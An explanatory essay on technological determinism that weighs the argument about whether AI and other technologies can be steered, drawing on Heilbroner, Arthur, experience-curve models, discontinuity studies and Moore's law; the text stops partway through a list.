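# Does technology evolve in ways that are hard to steer? Small steps, constraints, path dependence and the control of AI

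## What the argument claims and what steering a technology means

Technological determinism is a family of views on which technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. One determinist argument is that governments, companies and campaigners who try to guide a technology have little effect on where it ends up, because technologies advance through the accumulation of small improvements, and physics and cost allow only a few of these at any given moment. Writers have made versions of this argument about mills, railways and power stations, and some now make it about artificial intelligence (AI).

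Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, published a blunt version of the argument in October 2025. Its founders came from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI and that one of them, Tamay Besiroglu, had co-founded in 2022, as Fortune reported. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) claim that physical constraints and economic incentives will lead people to "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", and by much the same route, whatever anyone now chooses. They write that humanity is closer to a stream running down into a valley than to the captain of a ship, as people like to picture it. In their comparison, bans and crash programmes are barriers that delay the stream but don't stop it from reaching the valley floor.

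They conclude that AI agents that replace workers will come, because they will be far more useful than tools that only help workers. For example, someone using a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots that clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. On this view, the only choice left is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

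### Where the idea comes from

The sociologist William Ogburn proposed in 1922 that major inventions come first and that society adjusts to them after a delay, which he called cultural lag. The economist Robert Heilbroner went further in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), arguing that technology advances along a single avenue, so that the steam mill had to follow the hand mill and nuclear power had to follow electricity. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in *Convergence*, a chapter of *What Technology Wants* (2010), that much the same inventions should appear in much the same order if history ran again from the start. The science writer Matt Ridley described technology in *The Evolution of Everything* (2015) as changing by gradual trial and error from below, with little need for any particular inventor or planner.

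Some of these writers assert different things, because technological determinism combines two claims. Middlebury's *Technological Determinism*, an encyclopedia entry, distinguishes the claim that technology follows a path beyond cultural or political influence from the claim that technology organises society. Heilbroner also treated these as separate questions. He settled for what the philosopher William James had called "soft determinism" on the second. He thought machinery strongly influences how people organise work but leaves a good deal of politics open. The Soviet Union, for example, called itself socialist while using much the same machines as capitalist countries.

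Steering belongs to the half of the argument about technology's own path, and a person can reject that half while accepting that technology shapes society. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to the Mechanize founders by a self-described technodeterminist, takes this position. The writer believes that rice farming, which needs shared irrigation, produces different societies from wheat farming, which suits single families, and that societies that farm with ploughs become more patriarchal than those that farm with hoes. But the writer still thinks people can influence how an automated economy arrives. The belief that technology shapes society so strongly is why the writer worries about AI, because a government that no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to treat them well.

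### The argument in steps

Barnett and his co-founders give part of a longer argument. The whole of it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Technologies grow by small additions to what already exists.
2. Constraints leave few workable next steps at any time.
3. What people adopt becomes entrenched, so that leaving it costs more than keeping it.
4. Rivals punish those who abstain.
5. Therefore deliberate guidance can at most delay a technology.

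Heilbroner's work supports the premises about small additions and constraints. He observed that most advances look incremental in retrospect. Nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. His explanation was that a society's technology depends on what it knows and what it can make. A steam engine requires some understanding of steam and foundries that can cast large iron cylinders accurately, which is why James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton had such trouble fitting piston to cylinder. Heilbroner did not consider this proof, but he called the case plausible enough to deserve empirical study and said he knew of no such studies.

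Barnett and colleagues rely less on the size of the steps than on how technologies depend on earlier ones. Nobody can build a telescope before someone has learned to grind lenses, or light a street with electricity before someone can generate it. They also cite simultaneous inventions and the similarities between Aztec and Spanish civilisation as evidence, and they supply the premise that any nation that declines advanced AI will fall far behind its rivals.

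They do not argue for entrenchment, but one of their opponents does. Luke Drago, co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, replied to them three weeks later in *Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025). He warns that companies' incentive to build AI that assists people is strongest while ordinary people still have money to spend. If automation pushes enough of them out of work first, assistive AI may never become cheap enough to compete. He takes this as a reason to intervene now.

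So a critic of determinism can use the entrenchment premise just as well as a determinist can, and probably better. Small steps alone don't determine direction, since a series of them can lead anywhere. Constraints and rivalry lead everyone to the same outcome, while entrenchment works against that convergence. If people find an adopted technology very hard to leave, early choices last a long time, and early guidance matters a great deal. A determinist could answer that only one option was ever workable, but then constraints have already settled the outcome and entrenchment adds nothing to the argument.

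The image of the stream has the same problem. *Water Above the Ocean* notes that plenty of water never reaches the lowest point but sits in mountain lakes and glaciers, and that some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. Two streams that rise a few metres apart on a ridge can also end in different seas. The founders' picture works for a landscape with a single valley, and they need to show that technology has such a landscape.

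### What there is to steer

Steering a technology means deliberately changing whether people develop it, when they develop it, which technologies come before or after it, how they design it, or what they use it for. The Mechanize founders take different positions on these five targets.

| Target | What someone who steers it tries to change | What Barnett and colleagues hold |
|---|---|---|
| Whether | Whether anyone develops the technology at all | Nobody can prevent a technology with quick, overwhelming advantages |
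| When | The date of its arrival | People may be able to delay it, and can hasten it |
| Order | What comes before it and after it | Roughly the same whatever people choose |
| Design | The form it takes | Roughly the same; replacing workers beats assisting them |
| Use | What people do with it | Regulation may be possible |

They are thus determinists about three of the targets but make concessions on timing and use. Drago objects that people who truly thought their cause inevitable would not need to do anything for it, yet the Mechanize essay ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs. The concession on timing answers this objection, because someone who expects automation to bring medical cures has good reason to want it ten years sooner, even if it is coming anyway. Drago's objection about order is harder to answer. If the company can bring forward agents that replace people, ahead of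 tools that assist them, then the order in which the two arrive was not fixed.

A dependency tree leaves the order of inventions more open than the founders allow. Lens grinding must come before the telescope, and electricity generation before electric light, but either pair can come first, or the two can interleave. These requirements permit six of the 24 possible orders of the four inventions. Drago makes a similar argument about computer security, saying that defensive tools need not wait for offensive ones. He wants differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies, or slowing dangerous ones, so that protection comes first. The founders have to rely on incentives to rule this out, because the tree alone doesn't determine a single order.

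The railway helps keep the targets apart. Kelly quotes an old list of six men who each claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway, followed by the question of whether the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. If it was, that answers "whether" and perhaps narrows "when", but it leaves open what a country does with its railways. *Technological inevitability* (2008), an essay on technological causes in history, draws on Frank Dobbin's comparison of England, France and the United States, whose different "policy cultures" led them to use the same basic technology in substantially different ways. The essay includes a similar point about Chicago, where grain elevators and a futures market grew up to handle grain that arrived in bulk by rail, although other institutions would have served roughly as well. A person can therefore think that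 the electric railway was inevitable and also that societies could have used it in many different ways.

Heilbroner held a mixed view of this kind. He believed that technologies follow a settled sequence, but also wrote that social influence affects where people apply them. His example was the system of interchangeable parts. France and England introduced it independently, but it became established in neither country because it lacked government interest or a market. It succeeded in America, which had government support, high wages and no guild traditions.

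### How strong the conclusion is

Even for a single target, "technology is hard to steer" can mean several things. It can mean that no effort changes the outcome. It can mean that people succeed only if they spend a great deal of money or effort, often for years before they see a result. Or it can mean that steering works only at certain times, so an effort that would have succeeded early fails late.

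One clear success refutes the claim that steering is impossible, at least for that target, but it may still fit the claim that steering is costly. Drago cites renewable energy, which governments and investors funded long before it could compete with fossil fuels. If he is right that their money made the difference, steering was possible there but expensive. The claim about timing is the weakest of the three because it allows that steering may be effective, even cheap, for people who act at the right moment.

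Yet writers often offer evidence for this weaker claim as if it showed that steering a technology is impossible. Barnett and colleagues list three failures of control. Catholic monarchs of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries licensed and censored printing, but Protestantism still grew. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, but its restrictions collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

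In all three cases the authorities were trying to contain a technology that already existed and worked. People who think steering is impossible would expect these efforts to fail, and so would people who think it works only early on, so the cases can't show which view is right. They also concern the spread and use of a technology rather than whether anyone invents it. Historians can easily find late, failed attempts to suppress a popular product, because there are records of the laws, trials and smuggling, but they have very little evidence of ideas that people dropped at the sketch stage.

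A change in scope can hide the same slide. Drago points out that the founders first claim that technologies in general supposedly appear soon after their prerequisites do, then restrict the claim to technologies that confer a decisive advantage, such as nuclear weapons but not nuclear power. He calls the restricted claim unfalsifiable because any technology that people have held back can be dismissed as not decisive.

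That is partly fair. An observer can often judge in advance whether a technology has a good substitute by comparing the alternatives' costs and capabilities, so the restriction need not be circular. The founders' treatment of human cloning is weaker. They admit that it looks like a real counterexample, but reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to produce benefits and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. That may be true, but they name no date by which continued restraint would count against them, so no evidence that people now alive could gather would refute the claim.

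Finally, even if guidance can at most delay a technology, it doesn't follow that guidance changes little. *Water Above the Ocean* draws a comparison with the end of British rule. It argues that America, Canada, Australia and India were all going to become independent, because Britain was too small to run a distant empire for ever. Canada and Australia got there slowly and calmly. In India the change displaced millions of people, killed hundreds of thousands, and left the country in border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours. This political analogy can't establish how much the route matters for any particular machine, but it shows that the route can matter even when the outcome is fixed. The founders have to assume otherwise for "only delay" to sound like a small thing.

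## Accumulation: how technologies improve in small steps

The determinist argument begins with the premise that technologies improve incrementally, through changes that modify or recombine existing technology and each add a small gain. This premise combines two claims that are easy to confuse: that inventors build from what they already have, and that each thing they build is only slightly better than the last. It is very hard to find an invention that didn't draw on earlier technology, but easier to find one that was far better than anything before it.

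### Descent and combination

The historian George Basalla argued in *The Evolution of Technology* (1988) that every new artefact descends from an earlier one. The economist W. Brian Arthur explained how this happens in *The Nature of Technology* (2009). In his theory, a technology is a combination of components that are themselves technologies, and people can use any new technology as a component of later ones. The stock of components therefore grows as people invent.

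Arthur and a co-author, Polak, tested the idea in a computer simulation that combined logic gates, small circuits that turn on-or-off signals into other such signals, and worked towards several design goals. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), which reviews models of this kind, reports that the simulation reached complex circuits only after it had found circuits of intermediate complexity. More capable designs then replaced less capable ones. But Arthur and Polak did not model gains in performance, so their result supports the claim about combination but does not show how large those gains are.

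Étienne Fortier-Dubois has tried to draw the whole family tree. His historical tech tree, which he describes in the magazine Asterisk, puts more than 1,550 technologies on a timeline, from stone tools to robotaxis, with more than 1,700 connections between them. One line runs from gunpowder to cinema:

1. Chinese inventors made gunpowder in the 800s, and simple cannons followed.
2. By the 1330s, people in England had volley guns, which joined several cannons together.
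3. In the sixteenth century, gunmakers built weapons with revolving parts that could fire several shots in quick succession.
4. Samuel Colt improved the revolver in the nineteenth century and made it profitable to mass-produce.
5. In 1874 the astronomer Pierre Janssen borrowed the revolving mechanism for a camera that took a rapid series of pictures of Venus crossing the Sun.
6. Janssen's camera inspired Étienne-Jules Marey, a French scientist who studied movement, to build a "photographic gun" with a long barrel.
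7. Thomas Edison met Marey in Paris in 1889. Two years later Edison and William Dickson invented the kinetograph, which most historians consider the first movie camera.

Nobody knows what Marey and Edison discussed, so the last link is only likely.

This is good evidence of descent, but it reveals little about the size of the steps. Fortier-Dubois leaves out small improvements and includes an invention only if it gives people some new capability. He also built the tree by recording every case in which someone described an invention as an improvement or consequence of an earlier one, so he was bound to find many ancestors.

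Even when all the parts of an invention exist, nobody can tell when it will come. People have had water clocks for at least 3,500 years and blown glass for about 2,000, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. Fortier-Dubois accepts that nobody can extend the tree forward to find the next big technology. This makes technology hard to steer over long periods, since a sixteenth-century ruler who regulated gunmaking could not have planned for cinema.

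### How much of the gain comes from small changes

The chemical company DuPont gave the economist Samuel Hollander thirty years of detailed cost records, and much of its investment data, for several plants that made rayon, an artificial silk. In *The Sources of Increased Efficiency*, Hollander (1965) estimated how much of the plants' rising efficiency came from technical change and how much from economies of scale. Technical change accounted for a very high proportion. He also compared the contributions of different types of technical change.

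John Enos published a study of innovation in oil refining in 1962. Tremblay (1998), in *Informal Thinkering*, cites both men's work as showing that the gains from minor changes can add up to more than the gains from changes that need a lot of capital. Evidence from two industries doesn't show that this is usually the case.

Tremblay looked for the same pattern in nine pulp and paper mills in Canada and India. He spent five to ten days at each mill, interviewed staff for 20 to 30 hours, and collected five to seven years of production and financial records from between 1984 and 1991. He then compared each mill's productivity growth with its technical changes. Occasional big investments did little to explain why some mills did better than others. Continuing series of smaller investments explained much more, as did a steady stream of changes so minor that the mills never recorded them as capital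 spending.

There are two reasons not to read too much into this. First, Tremblay was explaining differences between mills, and big machines explain little of the difference if every mill can buy them from the same suppliers. They could still account for much of the progress that all the mills shared. Second, he found that the smaller investments were often linked to the big ones. If a mill installs a new machine and its staff spend five years adjusting it, the adjustments may add more than the installation did, but they still depend on the machine.

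### Improvement with little understanding

In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues published an experiment, run in Lille, that tested whether people who improve a technology in small steps need to know why their changes work. Students tried to speed up a wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of twelve positions, which allowed 20,736 arrangements. The students worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two arrangements and the resulting speeds.

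Across 14 chains, the average speed on a student's last attempt rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first student to about 146 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154. The students also predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. Their predictions did not improve, averaging 4.6 correct answers at the start of the chains and 4.5 at the end.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster. Students who inherited a theory about keeping the weights close to the axle learned more about that and less about the wheel's centre of mass, which also affects its speed.

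Högberg, Lombard and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 people (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). Wheel speeds rose again, but this time the written theories also improved from the first person in a chain to the fourth, and people with better theories tended to have faster wheels. Scores on the ten-pair test were unrelated to speed. Högberg and colleagues think the test was flawed, because people practised building wheels and then had to compare finished ones. They also describe a version in Lyon, where another team concluded that individuals' technical reasoning is important to improvement. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, a critic named Morin points out that the Lille students avoided arrangements that would reduce both acceleration and speed,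 so they were not tinkering at random.

So the experiments are good evidence that people improve a device by building on their predecessors' attempts. Partial understanding is clearly enough for this, but the experiments don't show that people can do it with no understanding at all.

The researchers' choice of goal matters more for steering. They asked for speed and got it. If they had asked for a wheel that took exactly thirty seconds to come down, the chains would presumably have produced one. People who improve something by trial and error still need a standard for what counts as better, and whoever sets that standard has considerable influence over the result.

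### The experience curve

Small gains often add up in a surprisingly regular way. The experience curve is the regularity that unit cost falls by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, which means all the units made so far. Economists and engineers often trace its use in manufacturing to a 1936 study of aircraft costs by T. P. Wright. The formula is:

C(x) = C(1) × x⁻ᵇ

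Here C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(x) is the cost of unit number x, and b determines how steeply costs fall. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give 0.8 as a typical value for this factor, so costs fall by 20% per doubling and b is about 0.32.

Suppose the first unit costs $1,000 and each doubling of total production cuts the unit cost by 20%. The second unit then costs $800, the fourth $640 and the eighth $512. After ten doublings, unit number 1,024 costs about $107, or about 11% of the original cost. The first doubling requires one extra unit, but the tenth requires 512. New technologies can therefore get cheap quickly, while a manufacturer that has already made a million units has to make another million to cut the cost by another 20%.

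Researchers disagree about whether cumulative production causes costs to fall. McNerney and colleagues cite work by Koh and Magee, who found that performance in several technologies improved at a steady exponential rate over time, and by Goddard, who argued that costs depend on the rate of production. These explanations are hard to separate when production grows steadily. If cumulative production doubles every two years, a 20% fall per doubling equals a fall of about 10.6% a year, so forecasts based on time would be as accurate as forecasts based on cumulative production. Lower costs can also increase production, because people buy more of something as it gets cheaper.

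### A model of trial and error

McNerney and colleagues built a model to explain why costs follow this kind of curve. It extends earlier work by Muth, who modeled factory staff as searching at random for better techniques.

In the simplest version of the model, a technology has one component, with a cost between 0 and 1. Someone proposes a replacement at random and keeps it if it is cheaper. Half of all proposals are cheaper when the current cost is 0.5, but only one in ten is when the cost is 0.1. A successful proposal halves the cost on average, so each halving takes about twice as many attempts as the one before. After t attempts the expected cost is 1/(1 + t), which has the same form as the experience curve when t is large.

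Real products have many parts, and changing one often affects others. Replacing a forklift with a conveyor belt may make it cheaper to move boxes but force a factory to rearrange its floor. In the full model, each attempt at improvement has four steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find all the components that a change to it affects, including itself. Call their number d.
3. Draw new random costs for all d components.
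4. Keep the new costs if their total is lower than before, and otherwise discard them.

A change now has to work out well for several components together, so fewer attempts succeed. If every component affects the same number of others, the cost of the whole product eventually falls in proportion to t raised to the power −1/(γd), where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component and d is what McNerney and colleagues call the design complexity. The exponent doesn't depend on the total number of components, so in the long run a product with thirty components improves at the same rate as one with ten if their components are equally interconnected and equally hard to improve.

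The formula gives these results when γ is 1:

| Components affected by each change (d) | Cost left after one doubling of attempts | Cost left after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 71% | 3% |
| 3 | 79% | 10% |
| 4 | 84% | 18% |

The row for three components is close to the 80% that is typical of real industries.

When some parts of a technology have more connections than others, the parts that are slowest to improve come to account for most of the cost and hold back the rest. McNerney and colleagues simulated three designs with seven components each, 50,000 times per design. A design with four equally slow components got cheaper fairly smoothly. A design with a single bottleneck stayed at the same cost for long periods, then dropped sharply in cost when a rare attempt to improve the bottleneck succeeded. The timing of the drops varied a lot from run to run. So the same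 trial and error can produce a steady trend or a series of jumps, depending on how the parts are connected.

The model shows that undirected tinkering is enough to produce an experience curve, but not that real curves arise this way. McNerney and colleagues proposed tests against real designs but did not carry them out. In the model, inventors learn nothing from earlier attempts and the connections between parts never change, though McNerney and colleagues accept that an intelligent designer should do better. The model also does not assume small steps. A new version of a component can cost a tenth of the old one, but the product's total cost falls only slightly because it has many other parts.

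Under the model, designers should be able to make costs fall faster over the long run by reducing the connections between components. A government choosing which of two low-carbon technologies to fund could in principle predict which will get cheaper sooner by comparing their designs, even before either has much of a track record.

### Sudden jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, looked for exceptions to gradual progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 37 trends (its summary gives 38), including building height, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives. For each new record, the team extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate the record represented. They counted ten years or more as a discontinuity and more than a hundred as a large one. Grace called a discontinuity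 "robust" only if she judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

The team found ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental ballistic missile and a high-temperature superconductor. Five more events caused robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. Another 48 departed from their trends by at least ten years, but those trends were too unclear for the departures to mean much.

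About 32% of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, and on average such jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. Both figures probably overstate how common jumps are. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* started from suggested examples of sudden progress and then chose measures related to them. Even in this sample, most progress came from smaller or less certain advances, so the premise of small steps is a good generalisation, though it has exceptions.

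Gradual progress can look sudden depending on what people measure, as the speed record for crossing the Atlantic shows. Aircraft improved gradually after 1903, when the Wright brothers' plane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909. But no aircraft could compete for the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When Alcock and Brown did so in 1919, they crossed about four times faster than the fastest regular liner, and sixteen years of small gains in speed showed up in the record at once. Missiles produced a similar jump. A ballistic missile must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so once rockets had enough range, they cut the delivery time between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace thinks someone following the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted this jump.

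Performance can also jump on one measure and not on another. The first Atlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words. That was much faster than a ship for a short message, but a ship would still have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were thousands of times more powerful than the same weight of TNT, whereas the best earlier explosives were about twice as powerful. But nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper for the same explosive effect.

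A technology's social effects can differ from what its design or performance would suggest. Grace found that US cotton production was growing just as fast before Eli Whitney's cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, as after it, though many people credit the gin with transforming the industry. Penicillin caused no abrupt change in American syphilis cases or deaths, and its main advantage over the previous drug may have been that it was much less unpleasant for patients. But a gain in speed can make an activity possible once it passes a threshold. Fortier-Dubois notes that nobody could forecast the weather until the telegraph carried reports faster than the air masses moved.

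Some jumps do come from a break in design. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* explains why using the example of chimpanzees, which make crude spears by biting the ends of branches. They might learn to bite more skilfully, but biting also crushes and dampens the wood fibres, which limits how sharp the spear can get. Making a sharper one means exploiting a different natural phenomenon. Nuclear weapons exploited a different phenomenon by using fission, which physicists had only recently discovered. Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, improved slowly from 1911 until researchers tried a new family of ceramics in the 1980s. The record temperature then rose from around 30 kelvin to about 125 within a few years. A break of this kind often begins a new run of improvements. Of Grace's trends, 15 had a sharp change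 in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity.

### What someone can still steer

Accumulation makes it hard to stop a technology from improving, because many people contribute and no single decision covers them all. In Tremblay's paper mills, some of the most useful changes never appeared in the accounts. BBVA OpenMind's *innovation by users* reports that Enos traced nearly all the most important innovations in oil refining to firms that used the technology. A government that wanted to halt such improvements would have to watch the users as well as the equipment makers. An engineer who declined to make one small change would barely affect the overall improvement.

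Unlike small steps, big jumps can often be traced to a decision by a particular person or organisation. Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the Great Eastern, about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, apparently because he thought it was a good idea. The ship lost money for years. Cyrus Field led all five attempts to lay an Atlantic telegraph cable and put in a lot of his own money, and Grace thinks his persistence may have brought fast transatlantic communication forward by years. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost the United States about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. These cases suggest that a single sponsor can matter most where progress is least gradual, although small steps leave more time to correct mistakes.

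Where progress is gradual, a buyer can still influence it through the experience curve, the tendency of unit costs to fall as total production grows. Suppose a new technology costs $100 a unit after the first 1,000 units, and an established rival costs about $51. If costs fall by 20% each time total production doubles, the new technology needs three doublings to catch up, or 7,000 more units. A government that covers the difference on each of those units spends just under $100,000, a little over a fifth of what they cost to make. After that, customers have reason to buy the new technology without a subsidy. If nobody covers the difference, they may never buy enough for it to get cheaper. The government influences which design people use and when it becomes affordable, without directing the engineering. Governments helped to lower the cost of solar power in this way.

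This works only if production itself lowers the cost. If costs would have fallen over time anyway, the government gets 7,000 units early but doesn't bring the price down any sooner. Manufacturers also have to learn from what they make. Tremblay cites studies showing that the gains depend on how well managers use their resources. Some of the firms in his own study made very little technical change, even though they all had research laboratories.

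## Constraints: what limits the next step

Small improvements can add up in any direction, so the determinist argument needs its second premise, that constraints leave only a few workable next steps at any time. A step may be unworkable because it violates a law of physics, needs a component that nobody has invented yet, lacks paying customers, or goes against the habits of the engineering profession. People can't change the laws of physics, but they can often remove the other obstacles.

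### Four kinds of constraint

Physical laws often rule out one way of doing something while leaving others open. For example, a heat engine driven by steam can turn at most a fraction 1 − T₁/T₂ of its heat into work, where T₂ is the temperature of the steam and T₁ that of the surroundings, both in kelvin. With surroundings at 20°C, the limit is 21% for steam at 100°C and 66% for steam at 600°C. No amount of money will get an engine past its limit, but metallurgists can raise the limit by making boilers that withstand hotter steam, and a wind turbine avoids it altogether because it doesn't run on heat.

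Missing prerequisites are a second constraint. In *The structure of invention* (2007), Arthur describes how an inventor starts with a need or a newly discovered effect, then looks for working parts that can meet the need or use the effect. Each part raises its own problems, and solving those may raise more, until everything left is something people can physically make. According to Cambridge University Press's *Technology and Society*, the ancient Egyptians could have built the light bulb itself from glass, metal and ceramics, but nobody invented it until the late nineteenth century, when people could produce electricity in a controlled way. The Egyptians probably couldn't have made a durable bulb, though, since that also needed a pump that could remove nearly all the air. The constraint eases when someone supplies the missing part, often while working on something else.

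Cost and demand can hold back a technology that already works. In 1970 AT&T, the American telephone company, began offering a video telephone service in Pittsburgh. It cost $160 a month, and customers could see only the few other subscribers. A few hundred people at most signed up, and AT&T abandoned the service. Cheaper components, richer customers or a government subsidy can relax this kind of constraint, and a tax can tighten it.

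A profession's habits also limit the next step, but they are harder to see. In the early 1930s most aircraft engineers worked on better piston engines and propellers. Frank Whittle, a young British air force officer, patented a jet engine in 1930, but the Air Ministry would not fund it, and he let the patent lapse in 1935 because he couldn't afford the £5 renewal fee. Private backers then paid for an engine, which ran in 1937. Outsiders and new sponsors can relax this constraint. But the ministry also had a technical reason to refuse, since the alloys of 1930 could barely withstand the heat inside a turbine. It can be hard to tell from the outside whether habit or a missing prerequisite is holding a technology back.

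The determinist argument is stronger where physical law limits the next step than where habit does. The fact that engineers keep taking similar steps isn't enough to tell which is limiting them.

### Paradigms and trajectories

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter introduced the term "natural trajectories" in 1977, in a review that AcaWiki's *In search of useful theory of innovation* summarises. They meant paths along which one advance leads to the next, with a momentum only loosely tied to changes in demand and cost. One of their examples was the DC-3, a 1930s airliner with a metal skin, low wings and piston engines. For more than two decades afterwards, designers mostly worked on making aircraft of that type larger and more efficient. Nelson and Winter also thought many industries shared a trajectory towards mechanisation and larger scale.

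Giovanni Dosi (1982), in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, explained such paths by comparing them to science, where the philosopher Thomas Kuhn had argued that researchers work within a shared "paradigm" until it breaks down. *Technological Regimes* quotes Dosi's definition of a technological paradigm as "a pattern of solution to selected technological problems", which draws on selected scientific principles and materials. A technological trajectory is the direction of improvement that engineers pursue within a paradigm. For the builders of piston airliners, the paradigm was the basic aircraft and the features worth improving, such as speed, range and take-off weight, and the trajectory was how those figures changed over the years.

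According to the STEPS Centre's summary of *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, Dosi thought that economic forces and institutions both influence which paradigm people adopt, but he could not offer a model to predict which one they would choose. He also admitted that the comparison with science might be tenuous. His theory implies that technology is hard to steer within a paradigm but easier to steer while people are choosing one.

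Cimoli and Dosi (1994), in *Technological Paradigms, Patterns of Learning And Development*, set out what the theory predicts. Engineers learn by exploring methods close to those they already use and by building on their own experience. Swiss firms, for example, became strong in marine engines although Switzerland has no coast, most plausibly because they already knew how to build machinery. As a result, a manufacturer seldom has many methods to choose from. Cimoli and Dosi expect one method, or very few, to beat the others whatever labour and machines cost.

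Suppose method A needs two hours of labour and one hour of machine time to make a product, while method B needs three hours of labour and two of machine time. A is cheaper at any wage, so if these are the only methods, a tax on labour won't change which one firms use. The tax can only work slowly, by giving someone a reason to invent a method that uses less labour. Method C, for example, might need one hour of labour and three of machine time. It would be the cheapest once an hour of labour cost more than twice as much as an hour of machine time.

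Engineers search only part of the range of possible methods. Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, quote Bernard de Mandeville, who wrote in the early eighteenth century that people credit genius for the warship when they should credit time and the experience of many generations. On their reading, each designer saw only a little way ahead and learned from earlier designers' mistakes. Engineers can also seldom predict from theory how a new design will perform, so trying something unfamiliar means paying for prototypes and tests. This gives firms a good reason to stay close to what they know.

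The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg explained that engineers decide what to work on next by looking for bottlenecks. High wages alone don't determine where they look, because a firm wants to cut all its costs. Cimoli and Dosi give the example of a machine tool. Making it run faster requires harder cutting materials, which in turn require changes to other parts of the machine. Each solution creates the next problem for the engineers to work on, so their work follows a sequence that nobody planned.

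Rosenberg's bottlenecks included strikes as well as technical problems. In the 1820s, striking cotton spinners stopped the mills near Manchester, and employers asked the engineer Richard Roberts for a spinning machine that needed fewer skilled workers, which he built. A law can presumably direct engineers' attention to a problem as this strike did, for instance by banning a material and leaving manufacturers to replace it.

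Cimoli and Dosi say that researchers have found regular patterns of improvement in aircraft, semiconductors, cars and farm equipment. Their theory implies that these patterns should persist when prices change and break when the underlying knowledge changes. But the patterns would also persist through price changes if a physical limit caused them, or if they continued only because everyone in the industry expected them to.

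### Trajectories as self-fulfilling prophecies

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that missiles had become steadily more accurate for decades partly because people believed they would, though many thought the trend was simply how guidance technology develops. Engineers who expect greater accuracy promise it to their sponsors. The sponsors pay for it, plan around it, and worry that a rival will get it first. Accuracy then improves, which confirms the expectation.

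His comparisons are the best evidence for this. The US Air Force needed great accuracy to hit Soviet missile silos. The Navy's first submarine missiles needed only to hit cities, so it initially gave accuracy less priority. Airliners used related navigation systems. Once these drifted by no more than about one nautical mile per hour of flight, airlines had little use for anything better, so manufacturers worked on reliability and cost instead. If physics had pushed guidance towards ever greater accuracy, airliners should have shown the same trend as missiles.

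A trajectory is still hard to change, because a single engineer who stops believing in it will lose the contract to someone who still does. It changes direction only when many people revise their expectations at about the same time, or when a sponsor as large as an air force asks for something else.

Moore's law allows a harder test, because the trend is unusually long and the industry wrote down its expectations. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had doubled every year. In 1975 he changed his forecast to a doubling every two years. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Apple sold a laptop chip with 57 billion in 2021. That is about 25 million times as many, or one doubling roughly every two years.

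If engineers make a transistor 30% shorter and narrower, it takes up about half the area, so twice as many fit on a chip. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed in 1974 that if engineers also reduce the voltage in proportion, the smaller transistors switch faster and the chip doesn't get hotter. Very few technologies improve in so many ways at once when people shrink them. These gains gave every chipmaker the same reason to make transistors smaller.

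But the timing of the next generation of chips depends on coordination among suppliers, not on physics alone. The machines that print circuits, the light-sensitive chemicals and the testing equipment all have to be ready together. They come from different companies, each of which must invest years ahead and would have no buyers if it were ready three years early. *Recipes and Economic Growth*, by the economist Charles Jones, notes that the most advanced printing machines weigh 180 tons and combine inputs from 5,000 suppliers.

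American chipmakers therefore began to draw up a shared roadmap in 1992, and companies from Europe and Asia joined later in the decade. For each future generation of chips, the roadmap listed what every part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve and by when. The companies used red to mark the targets that nobody yet knew how to meet. These were the kind of bottleneck Rosenberg described, identified years before engineers ran into them, so researchers and suppliers could see where to put their money.

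Three episodes help to separate the physics from the coordination:

- The trend was 27 years old when the roadmap began, so the industry didn't need a formal plan to sustain it. Informal expectations may have done the same job, since chipmakers had known Moore's forecast from the start.
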